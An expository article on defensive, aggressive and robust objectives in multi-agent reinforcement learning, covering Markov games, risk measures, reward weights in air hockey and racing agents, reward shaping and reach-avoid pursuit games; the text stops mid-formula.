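# Defensive, aggressive and robust objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

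## Games, rewards and the three kinds of objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, such as two players in a video game or a group of robots on a factory floor. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so an agent may learn to protect itself from the others, to attack them, or to hedge in case they turn out worse than expected. The designer influences the outcome mainly through the reward and the quantity that training maximises. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea of the field as specifying what the agent should want while leaving open how it should behave.

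### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses as the framework for competitive learning. It has $n$ agents and a set of states. In state $s$, every agent $i$ simultaneously chooses an action $a_i$, and these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, and each agent receives its own reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and joint action.

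The policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each of agent $i$'s actions in each state, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everybody else. Over an episode of $T$ steps the agent collects the return

$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return varies from episode to episode, because policies and environments both involve chance. Its expected value is $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. The second argument is what single-agent learning lacks: the same policy can do very well against one opponent and terribly against another.

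Agents often see only part of the state. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the partially observable Markov game as the general case. In such a game, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ and has to act on it. A poker player who cannot see the other hand is in this position, and so is an agent that cannot yet tell whether another agent is harmless.

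How the agents' rewards relate determines how much conflict there can be. In a two-player zero-sum game, $r_2 = -r_1$, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a team game, all agents share a single reward. The remaining games are general-sum, such as one between two drivers who each want to go first but also want to avoid a crash.

In a zero-sum game, an agent's return minus its opponent's is twice its own return, so harming the opponent and maximising its own return are the same goal. In a team with one shared reward, the difference between the agents' returns is always zero. Harming the other agent and maximising one's own return are separate goals only in general-sum games, or where a designer has altered the rewards of a zero-sum game.

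A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that makes $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ as large as possible. In a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ every agent plays a best response to the rest:

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

For two-player zero-sum games the minimax theorem adds something stronger:

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

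Both sides equal the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that value against any opponent. In general-sum games, an equilibrium policy is a best response to the others' equilibrium policies, but it has no such guarantee and may do badly if they play something else.

A learner has to get its opponents from somewhere. If the opponent's policy $\pi_2$ never changes, one can average over its actions,

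$$P'(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2),$$

and treat it as part of the environment. The game then becomes a one-player problem, as Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Their objection is that the agent does not know in advance which opponent it will meet. Self-play is a common remedy: the agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. It changes which opponents the agent meets in training and leaves the reward function as it was.

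### Reward, objective and behaviour

People who call an agent "defensive" may mean its reward, its training objective or its behaviour, which are distinct. The reward function $r_i$ sets how many points the agent gains or loses at each step. A policy's return varies across episodes and opponents, and the training objective combines these returns into the single number that learning tries to increase. The agent's resulting behaviour depends on the environment and the other agents as much as on the designer's choice of reward or objective.

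The ordinary objective is an average: the expected return $J_i$, averaged again over whatever opponents training supplies. A worst-case objective puts a minimum in place of the average over opponents,

$$\max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i} \in \mathcal{U}} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of opponents the designer wants to be ready for.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. For a payoff $Z$ that one wants to be large, Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it at level $\alpha$ as

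$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta[Z] \, d\beta.$$

Here $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta[Z]$ is the smallest $z$ such that $Z \le z$ with probability at least $\beta$. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the ordinary mean, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the worst possible outcome. Equivalently, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the lowest mean that an imaginary adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. This second definition is often easier to work with.

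A minimum over opponents guards against the worst opponent but still averages over luck in the play against each one, while a CVaR of the return also guards against bad luck.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that rewriting the reward mostly cannot replace a special objective. In their example, one policy reliably earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, but a cautious designer may still prefer the first. The designer could try to express this preference with a new reward that makes large returns count for proportionally less while ranking all possible trajectories in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, any reward that preserves this ranking gives a return that is just a rescaled and shifted copy of the original, so the second policy still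 has the higher mean.

They also studied agents with several rewards. For such an agent, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Taking their minimum does not qualify, except in degenerate cases such as when one reward is always the lowest. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a reward based only on the current state and action cannot reflect that history.

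The theorems concern only the ranking of all policies, good and bad. If a designer just needs one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some ordinary reward will always achieve this, but the designer would have to know the policy beforehand. The minimum in the theorem is also taken over several rewards in one environment, whereas a worst case over opponents keeps the reward fixed and varies the opponent. The theorem therefore strongly suggests a similar result for opponents but does not prove it.

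### Defensive, aggressive and robust objectives

A defensive objective rewards an agent for preventing losses that another agent would cause. An aggressive objective rewards it for lowering another agent's return, or for gains that require risking its own losses in a contest. A robust objective scores a policy by its worst or near-worst return over a stated set of opponents, teammates or environments. Because "robust" describes how returns are aggregated rather than what is rewarded, a robust objective can also be defensive or aggressive. For example, a guard that is penalized only for break-ins, and scored by its result against the most capable intruder in a set, has an objective that is both defensive and robust.

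Aggression, in the sense of lowering another agent's return, comes in degrees. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) represents the degree by an angle $\theta$, weighting a player's own cost by $\cos\theta$ and the opponent's by $\sin\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the player is selfish and minimises only its own cost. At $\theta = -\pi/2$ it is purely competitive and tries only to raise the opponent's cost. Maximising one's own return minus the opponent's corresponds to $\theta = -\pi/4$, halfway between the two.

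Authors do not use "aggressive" and "defensive" consistently. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024), an "aggressive" robot will risk conceding a goal in order to score. Oh and colleagues penalised the aggressive version of their fighting-game agent for every passing moment and for its distance from the opponent. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), "defensive" describes the fighter's behaviour, which is recognisable mainly because the fighter stands further away.

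"Robust" is also ambiguous unless the author states what varies and by how much. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) contrasts a setting where an adversary corrupts the agent's observations with one where the agent sees the true state but its action leads to the worst available outcome. A policy that tolerates corrupted observations may still fail when the dynamics shift. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the worst case over the environment's transition probabilities, even though the game also has opponents.

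### One decision, four criteria

A small example shows how much the criteria can differ. An agent meets an opponent that stays peaceful with probability 0.9 and strikes with probability 0.1. The agent can trade, guard, raid or withdraw, and it must choose before it knows whether the opponent will strike. The second and third columns give the agent's payoff and then the opponent's. "Average own loss" keeps the agent's negative payoffs and counts every gain as zero.

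| Action | If peaceful (own, other) | If it strikes (own, other) | Average own return | Average own loss | Average own minus other | Worst own return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 5, 5 | −4, 6 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −4 |
| Guard | 1, 3 | −1, −1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1 |
| Raid | 3, −3 | −2, −2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 5.4 | −2 |
| Withdraw | −0.5, 4 | −0.5, 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

If the agent maximizes its own average return, it should trade, which earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.1. If only losses count, it should guard, which loses 1 under a strike and nothing otherwise. Strikes happen one time in ten, so the average is −0.1. If the objective is the agent's own return minus the other's, raiding is best by a wide margin, with a lead of 6 in peace and 0 under a strike, or 5.4 on average. If the agent maximizes its worst-case return, it should withdraw, which always returns −0.5.

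Defensive and robust objectives change different parts of the problem, though they are easy to confuse because Guard and Withdraw both look cautious. The defensive objective here changes the reward by ignoring gains, but still uses the average. The robust objective keeps the original reward and uses the worst case instead of the average. The defensive choice therefore depends on how often strikes occur. Guard has the smallest expected loss when strikes occur less than half the time, and Withdraw does when they occur more often. The robust choice is Withdraw at any strike frequency above zero.

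The defensive choice also depends on what counts as a loss. The losses in the table include the 0.5 that the agent loses by withdrawing. A designer might instead count only the extra damage from a strike compared with peace. That damage is 9 for a trader, 5 for a raider, 2 for a guard and 0 for an agent that has withdrawn, so this version of the defensive objective also selects Withdraw. It matches the worst-case choice only because of the numbers in this example. If the agent lost 1.5 by withdrawing, Guard would have the best worst case, at −1, but the version that counts only strike damage would still select Withdraw.

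A small negative weight on the other agent's return is enough to switch an agent from Trade to Raid. If the objective is the agent's own return minus $w$ times the other's, Trade and Raid tie at $w = 0.2$, where both score 3.08, and Raid scores higher above that. On the angular scale, this tie is about 11 degrees from pure selfishness.

Under CVaR, an agent rewarded only for its own payoff, with no term for the opponent's return, can still end up raiding because raiding is a moderately safe way to earn. As $\alpha$ falls from 1, Trade stays best down to $\alpha = 0.2$. The best action is then Raid between 0.2 and 0.15, Guard between 0.15 and about 0.133, and Withdraw below that. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the imaginary adversary can multiply the probability of a strike by five, from 0.1 to 0.5, and at those odds trading and raiding both average 0.5. With a slightly more powerful adversary, raiding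 is better because it loses less under a strike.

The analysis so far treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose instead that the opponent sees the agent's action first and plays a best response to it. If the agent trades, the opponent strikes because it gets 6 rather than 5. If the agent raids, the opponent strikes because it gets −2 rather than −3. If the agent guards, the opponent doesn't strike, because striking would give it −1 rather than 3. The agent then gets −4 from trading, −2 from raiding, −0.5 from withdrawing and 1 from guarding, so an entirely selfish agent would guard.

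This responsive opponent differs from the worst-case one, which would strike the guard even if it lost 4 by doing so. In a zero-sum game the two would be the same, because whatever hurts the agent most also gives the opponent its highest payoff. If neither side can see the other's choice, one Nash equilibrium is for the agent to play Withdraw and the opponent to strike with probability 1, because no other action earns the agent more than −0.5, and the opponent gets 4 whether it strikes or not.

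An observer who saw only the agent guarding could not tell what it had learned to maximise. The agent would guard if its reward counted only losses, if it had a CVaR objective with $\alpha = 0.14$, or if it was simply self-interested and faced an opponent that observes it before attacking.

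## Setting a playing style with reward weights

The simplest way to make an agent more defensive or more aggressive is to change the rewards and penalties it receives for particular events. Orsula did this for the 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge, in which teams supplied controllers for simulated robot arms that played air hockey against each other. The entry, submitted under the team name SpaceR, is old for this field, but its rewards are simple enough to work through by hand.

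### Three rewards for air hockey

A match lasted 15 minutes. A robot received a fault whenever the puck stayed on its side of the table for more than 15 seconds, and three faults cost a point. Orsula trained agents in three styles with the same learning algorithm, DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and practises inside it. The agents also had the same network design, observations and actions. Only the rewards differed:

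| Style | Scoring a goal | Conceding a goal | Causing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

These rewards are sparse: nothing else in the game earns or costs anything.

Suppose an agent can leave its goal exposed to go for a shot. The attack scores with probability $p$ and concedes with probability $q$. If the reward for scoring is $w$ and the penalty for conceding is 1, the attack has an expected reward of $wp - q$, so the agent gains from attacking when $wp > q$. The balanced agent needs $p > 1.5q$ and the aggressive agent needs $p > q$. The defensive agent gets no reward for scoring, so by this rule it never gains from attacking. An attack that scores 30% of the time and concedes 25% of the time has an expected reward of +0.05 for the aggressive agent and −0.05 for the balanced one.

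The aggressive weights are close to the scoring rules of the match, where a goal is worth one point to either side and three faults make up a point. The "aggressive" agent therefore plays for roughly the best expected score, while the balanced agent is more cautious than the rules require. Orsula chose the extra caution after watching agents with equal weights keep the mallet near the centre of the table and eagerly try to intercept the puck. These agents often conceded as a result, especially against unfamiliar opponents.

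The break-even rule may explain why unfamiliar opponents were a problem. An agent learns $p$ and $q$ from the opponents it trains against. With equal weights, it accepts attacks down to $p = q$, and against a slightly stronger opponent those marginal attacks lose goals on average. At a weight of 2/3, the riskiest attack it accepts has $p = 1.5q$, so the chance of conceding can be 50% higher than in training before the attack concedes more goals than it scores on average. The lower weight therefore gives a safety margin against misjudging the opponent, but the designer has to set the size of that margin in advance.

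The rule assumes that play continues in the same way whatever happens. In Orsula's training, however, a goal ended the episode, so scoring also removed the risk of conceding later. Let $V$ be the expected reward from playing on without attacking. If the attack leads to no goal, play continues and is still worth $V$, so attacking is better when

$$wp - q > (p+q)V.$$

$V$ is negative for the defensive agent, because the agent can only lose points. If $V = -0.2$, for example, the agent should attack when $p > 4q$, even though it gets no reward for scoring.

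If every episode ended in a goal and rewards were not discounted, an agent that scores first with probability $P$ would have an expected return of $wP - (1-P) = (1+w)P - 1$. The same policy would maximise this for all three values of $w$, so the three rewards would not produce three styles. They can do so only because discounting makes a late goal matter less than an early one and because some episodes end with a fault or a stuck puck, which a designer who reads only the reward table could easily miss.

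### Choosing opponents and switching by score

Orsula also used agents of the three styles as training opponents. First, an agent of each style trained by self-play against a pool of frozen opponents, which initially held only the organisers' baseline controller. The opponent for each episode was chosen at random from the pool, and a new copy of the learner was added every 1,000 episodes. Orsula stopped this training once the agents behaved stably.

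In the second step, a new balanced agent started training from scratch against a pool of 25 opponents, made up of the baseline and eight saved versions of each style, so it met risky attackers and pure defenders from its first episode. The pool was already full, so each later copy of the learner replaced a random member. About half of the original opponents would be gone after 17,000 episodes.

Self-play had a large effect, which came entirely from the change in training opponents. Two agents trained with the same balanced reward, one through self-play and the other only against the baseline. Over 20 matches, the self-play agent beat the baseline by an average of 6.1 to 0.2. The other agent beat the baseline by 14.5 to 0.1 but lost to the self-play agent by 0.7 to 14.3. It had learned to exploit the baseline, so its wins there did not show general skill.

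For the tournament, Orsula combined the three styles into an ensemble that estimated the score from its observations. It normally used the balanced policy, but switched to the aggressive one when behind and the defensive one when far ahead. This rule makes sense because the aim of a match is to finish ahead. A team that is one goal behind with time for one more attack can accept a 20% chance of scoring and a 50% chance of conceding. The attack worsens its goal difference by 0.3 on average, but the team would lose anyway if it did nothing. None of the three policies could have learned to adapt to the score on its own, because the observations did not include the score and each training episode ended at the first goal.

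SpaceR finished second of seven teams. It won 7 matches and lost 4, but scored only 31 goals and conceded 97, according to *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024). It conceded 83 of those goals in its four defeats, all against the teams AiRLIHockey and Air-HocKIT. SpaceR was also behind in two of the matches it won, 1–7 and 2–6, but was given the wins because its opponents had broken too many safety limits on the robot's movements.

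Neither Orsula nor Liu and colleagues report a direct comparison of the three styles, or of the ensemble with the balanced policy alone. The tournament results cannot replace these comparisons, because SpaceR switches to the aggressive policy when it is behind. That policy would therefore have been in use during most of the heavy defeats even if it was the best choice available. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the competition taught them little about high-level tactics, except that a faulty high-level policy can lose games.

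Air-HocKIT, which beat SpaceR 24–8 and 23–4, instead trained five policies for separate tasks and switched among them with a hand-written rule based mainly on the puck's position and speed. Its policy for stopping fast shots received −100 for conceding and zero otherwise, which is Orsula's defensive reward on a larger scale and without the fault penalty. A purely defensive reward is easier to use here because another policy takes over once the shot is stopped. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar division for simulated fighter aircraft, with separate policies and rewards for attack and evasion. Air-HocKIT's victories are weak evidence for this approach, though, because the two teams' controllers differed in many other ways.

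### When an added reward changes the best policy

Sparse rewards can make learning slow, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. In air hockey, a designer could give the agent a reward of 0.01 for every step the puck spends in the opponent's half. The simulation ran at 50 steps per second, so the agent could collect up to 7.5 points, before discounting, in the 15 seconds before the opponent received a fault, while a goal is worth at most 1. The best policy might then be to keep the puck in the opponent's half and avoid scoring.

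Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, that gives a number to each state. Here it could be higher the closer the puck is to the opponent's goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when the puck moves forward and pays when it comes back. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

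$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in every final state, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

*MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course project on wargames by Wang and Soatto, traces this idea to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. That paper also proved that, among added terms based on states and actions, only potential-based ones are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

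The cancellation also works with several agents. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the shaping term changes the expected return of each of an agent's policies by the same constant, so the agent's best responses and the game's Nash equilibria are unchanged. But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Wang and Soatto cite 2011 work by Devlin and Kudenko showing that this can improve or worsen performance.

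Shaping and style weights therefore have different purposes. A potential-based shaping term may help an agent learn faster, but it cannot make a defensive policy best if an aggressive one was best before. To change an optimal agent's style, the designer has to change how the reward ranks policies, which also changes the problem the agent is solving.

### Measured effects in racing and driving

Later studies compared styles directly. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Their method takes pairs of recorded races, labelled by which race better fits the desired style, and finds reward weights that rank the races the same way. They learned only two weights, one for overtaking and one for a collision penalty, and left the rest of the reward unchanged.

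The default reward set both the overtaking weight and the collision penalty to 0.5. For aggressive driving, the method raised the overtaking weight to about 2.7 and cut the collision penalty almost to zero. For timid driving, it set the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision penalty to about 2.4. The researchers trained new agents with these rewards and tested them in three-lap races, where each agent started last behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They averaged the results over 552 car models.

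The aggressive agents collided and left the track significantly more often than the default agents, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that they lost the time they gained because contact can spin a car and the ground beside the track slows it down. The timid agents attempted fewer overtakes than the default agents, collided and left the track less often, and finished further back.

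These differences might be smaller in an ordinary training run. The researchers saved many versions of each agent during training and tested the ones that best showed the intended style. They selected the default agents the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it is between the most aggressive or most timid drivers that each reward produced.

In road driving, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a single network to drive in many styles. At the start of each training episode, every car drew ten reward settings at random and received them as part of its observation. The network learned how to drive under each combination, and a user can later choose a style by fixing the settings. Three of the settings give a good idea of the styles:

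| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which the car pays a penalty (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time to collision below which the car pays a penalty (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The researchers also changed one setting of the normal driver at a time. Cutting the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised the share of test scenarios in which the car caused a collision only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the penalty for getting too close to the car ahead raised that share by nearly as much, 1.1 percentage points, and made the car 0.74 m/s faster.

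The small effect of the collision weight is less surprising given that the weight is only part of what a car loses in a crash. The penalty also includes a tenth of the car's speed, or about 0.9 at the normal driver's average of 8.95 m/s. A crash also removes the car from the road, so it can no longer earn the reward of 1 for reaching its destination. If the car would otherwise have arrived, lowering the weight therefore reduces the total loss by a little more than half, from about 4.9 to 2.2. As in air hockey, the event that ends an episode brings a loss or gain that its weight does not include. *RIFT* (2025), a traffic simulator, has a similar speed-dependent penalty. Its aggressive drivers have a collision weight of 5 instead of the normal 20, but at a speed of 10 the total penalty only halves, from 30 to 15.

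A cautious driving style can protect the car that adopts it but make driving harder for others. Distelzweig and colleagues tested several driving programs in traffic made up of each style. PDM, a rule-based planner, reached its destination in 21.3% of difficult scenarios when the surrounding cars were aggressive, but in only 8.7% when they were cautious. It also caused more collisions in cautious traffic (6.9% against 3.4%). The cautious cars kept large gaps and sometimes stayed at the entrance to an intersection until the end of the test, which blocked PDM because it could not change lanes.

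*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of control to a Gran Turismo agent. The agent has adjustable weights for overtaking, defending its position, and saving tyres and fuel. A separate control sets its aggressiveness through the distance it keeps from other cars. Such weights let users choose a style on demand, but tactics can appear without them. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones with a sparse reward for winning learned to overtake and block each other, although the reward had no term for either.

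### Caution on both sides

Weights that make one agent sensibly cautious can produce a stalemate when both sides have them. Suppose two balanced air hockey agents, which each receive 2/3 for scoring and −1 for conceding, face an exchange in which the first scores with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The first gains from the exchange only if $p > 1.5q$, and the second only if $q > 1.5p$. Whenever $p/q$ lies between 2/3 and 1.5, both do better by avoiding it. Each goal lowers their combined reward by 1/3, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the two opponents share an interest in preventing goals.

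Wang and Soatto saw something like this in MiniHedgemony, a simplified version of a defence-planning game by the research organisation RAND. An attacker and a defender allocate limited resources over 20 turns, choosing their moves simultaneously. When rewards followed the game's own scoring, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The researchers then tried two changes. One penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the other penalised agents for their actions, as designers of network defenders also do. Both changes led to passive play and more games that ran out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

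Wang and Soatto attribute the agents' passivity to double counting, since the game already rewards caution without the added terms. The shared interest in avoiding conflict may also have contributed. The evidence is limited because the agents with altered rewards never improved steadily enough to pass the researchers' test for comparing styles, so some of their passivity may be a failure to learn. In air hockey, this kind of stalemate is harder to sustain because the side with the puck has to send it across the table within 15 seconds or take a fault.

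## Guarding a place against an attacker

Many defensive tasks consist of keeping an intruder out of a place. Control theorists study them as reach-avoid games, in which an attacker tries to reach a target region and a defender tries to catch it first. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan et al., 2026) traces these games to the mathematician Rufus Isaacs's theory of differential games, which take place in continuous time. An analyst can sometimes tell who will win a reach-avoid game from the starting positions alone, whereas the designers of racing and air hockey agents chose reward weights and then watched what the agents did.

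### The value function and the barrier

The state $x$ holds the positions of both players. It changes at the rate $f(x, a, d)$, where $a$ and $d$ are the attacker's and defender's movements. Let $g(x)$ be the attacker's depth inside the target, which is negative outside it. Let $c(x)$ be the gap between the players minus the defender's capture radius, so that $c(x) \le 0$ means capture. Following Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, a chase that runs from time $t$ to time $T$ has the score

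$$S = \max_{s \in [t,T]} \min\Big\{ g(x(s)),\ \min_{\tau \in [t,s]} c(x(\tau)) \Big\}.$$

The score is positive exactly when the attacker gets inside the target at some moment $s$ before the defender catches it. A single moment of success decides the score, which is undiscounted and, unlike a return, is not a sum of rewards.

The value function is the score when both sides play as well as possible:

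$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\delta} \sup_{a} S.$$

Here $\delta$ is the defender's strategy, a rule that can react to the attacker's moves so far but not to its future ones. From starting positions where $V$ is negative, the defender has a strategy that keeps out every attacker. Where $V$ is positive, the attacker has a way to get in whatever strategy the defender uses. The surface $V = 0$ that separates these two sets of starting positions is the barrier.

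The value function solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which for this game is

$$\min\Big\{ c - V,\ \max\big\{ g - V,\ \tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V) \big\} \Big\} = 0, \qquad H(x, \lambda) = \max_a \min_d \lambda \cdot f(x, a, d),$$

with $V = \min\{c, g\}$ at the final time $T$. The gradient $\nabla V$ describes how the value changes as each player moves, so $H$ is the rate of change when the attacker pushes the value up as hard as it can and the defender pushes it down. While the chase is undecided, $\partial V / \partial t + H = 0$: the value stays constant as long as neither side makes a mistake. The other two terms set limits. The value can never exceed $c$, because the current gap to the defender caps the score. It also cannot fall below the smaller of $g$ and $c$, because the attacker can always settle for its present position.

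If both players can turn instantly and have top speeds $v_A$ and $v_D$, then

$$H = v_A \lVert \nabla_A V \rVert - v_D \lVert \nabla_D V \rVert,$$

where the two gradients are taken with respect to each player's own position. Both should run at full speed, the attacker in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest and the defender in the direction in which it falls fastest. A solution of the equation therefore gives the best move from every position as well as the winner.

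### The midway line

With one player on each side, geometry can often replace the equation. Zhao and colleagues use the attack region, the set of points $p$ that the attacker can reach before a defender with capture radius $\rho$ can stop it:

$$\frac{\lVert x_A - p \rVert}{v_A} \le \frac{\lVert x_D - p \rVert - \rho}{v_D}.$$

The attacker wins if this region touches the target. With equal speeds and capture only on contact ($\rho = 0$), the region contains every point at least as close to the attacker as to the defender. Its edge is the line midway between the players, and the defender wins if the whole target lies on the defender's side of that line.

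Suppose the target is a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the attacker starts at (0, 6). A defender at (8, 0) loses because the whole target is on the attacker's side of the line midway between the two players. The attacker can run 5 units straight down to (0, 1), which is 8.1 units from the defender. A defender at (3, 0) wins because the whole target is on the defender's side of the midway line, which passes 2.01 units from the origin. The closest the attacker can get to the target is (−0.9, 1.8), about one unit from its edge.

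A defender can lose even when it is closer to the target than the attacker is. This happens to a defender at (5, 0), because the attacker can reach the far side of the target first. On this axis, to the right of the target, the barrier is at about 4.57.

The defender at (3, 0) can guarantee a win by mirroring the attacker's every movement across the midway line. The line then stays fixed, and the attacker cannot cross it without running into the defender. A defender following this rule may never catch an attacker that keeps its distance, so winning here means only that the target stays safe.

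If the defender is faster than the attacker and $\rho = 0$, the attack region shrinks from half the plane to a disc. If the losing defender at (8, 0) could move twice as fast as the attacker, the disc would end 0.77 units short of the target, so the defender would win.

### Dividing the work among several defenders

Every player in the plane adds two coordinates to the state. A solver that stores $V$ on a grid with 100 points per coordinate needs $10^8$ values for one against one and $10^{24}$ for three against three, which is far too many to store.

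Zhao and colleagues instead ask whether each defender, or each pair of defenders, can stop each attacker. A matching algorithm then assigns defenders to stop as many attackers as possible. With 20 players on each side, this requires solving 4,200 small problems instead of one equation in 80 coordinates. Larger groups of defenders need no separate check because, under optimal play, at most two defenders determine where an attacker's run ends. In a simulated three-against-three game, two defenders teamed up against one attacker, the third caught another, and the last attacker got in.

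Such a plan guarantees the captures it counts, since each defender or pair of defenders can win its own small game. A better plan may exist, partly because this one assumes that a defender drops out after one capture.

Solving tasks separately can also give the wrong answer when one player has several tasks. Hirsch and colleagues illustrate this with a point that starts at −2 on a number line. One player wins if the point ever enters the interval between −1 and 1, or if it is below 1 at the end. The opponent can prevent either outcome by pushing steadily in one direction, but not both, because a point that ends at 1 or above must have crossed the interval. Similarly, a lone defender may be able to stop either of two attackers but not both.

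Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games*, object that pairing methods need a lot of computation in large battles and usually assume that defenders are faster than attackers. They place the defenders on a ring around the target and give each a sector. The sector boundaries shift to balance the number of approaching attackers, and if the attackers are far enough apart, each defender faces at most one. In simulations, slower defenders stopped faster attackers because they were already in the attackers' path, and each defender's computing time stayed nearly constant as the group grew.

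### Rewards in place of the value function

A learned defender trains against simulated attackers without having to solve for the barrier. Its reward must supply the information that the value function would have provided.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Target Defense with Multiple Defenders and an Agile Attacker*, trained three defenders against one attacker that could move and turn faster than them. Their method, now called ARBoids, adds a learned correction to Boids, a set of rules that imitates flocking. The rules make each defender keep its distance from its neighbours, match their velocity, stay with the group and move towards the attacker.

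*Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of up to 50 defenders to protect a dome in three dimensions, with wind and 16 types of vehicle dynamics. It first solves the one-on-one game without wind. The attacker heads for the point on the dome where its lead over the defender is largest, and the barrier consists of the starting positions where this lead is zero. For larger teams, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard pairing method, assigns each defender an attacker, which the defender then learns to intercept.

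| Event or behaviour | ARBoids | Perimeter defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | −100 | No penalty |
| Capture | +100, or +50 for a teammate within 8 m of the attacker | +10 |
| Approaching the attacker | Up to +15 in total, in three steps at 25, 15 and 5 m | +10 for each unit of distance closed |
| Position relative to teammates | Formation term at every step | −0.03 per step for each teammate that is too close |
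| Passing time | No penalty | −0.01 per step |

ARBoids penalizes the breach itself, whereas a perimeter defender whose attacker gets through only misses the 10 points for an interception. The perimeter reward therefore protects the dome only if catching attackers is equivalent to keeping them out. It also allows some risk to teammates, since a defender would have to spend 333 steps too close to one of them to cancel out the reward for a single interception.

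The ARBoids attraction term is almost potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor and so pays slightly for staying close. The formation term is

$$r_{\text{form}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u \cdot \frac{D}{\lVert D \rVert} - \frac{\lVert D \rVert}{n},$$

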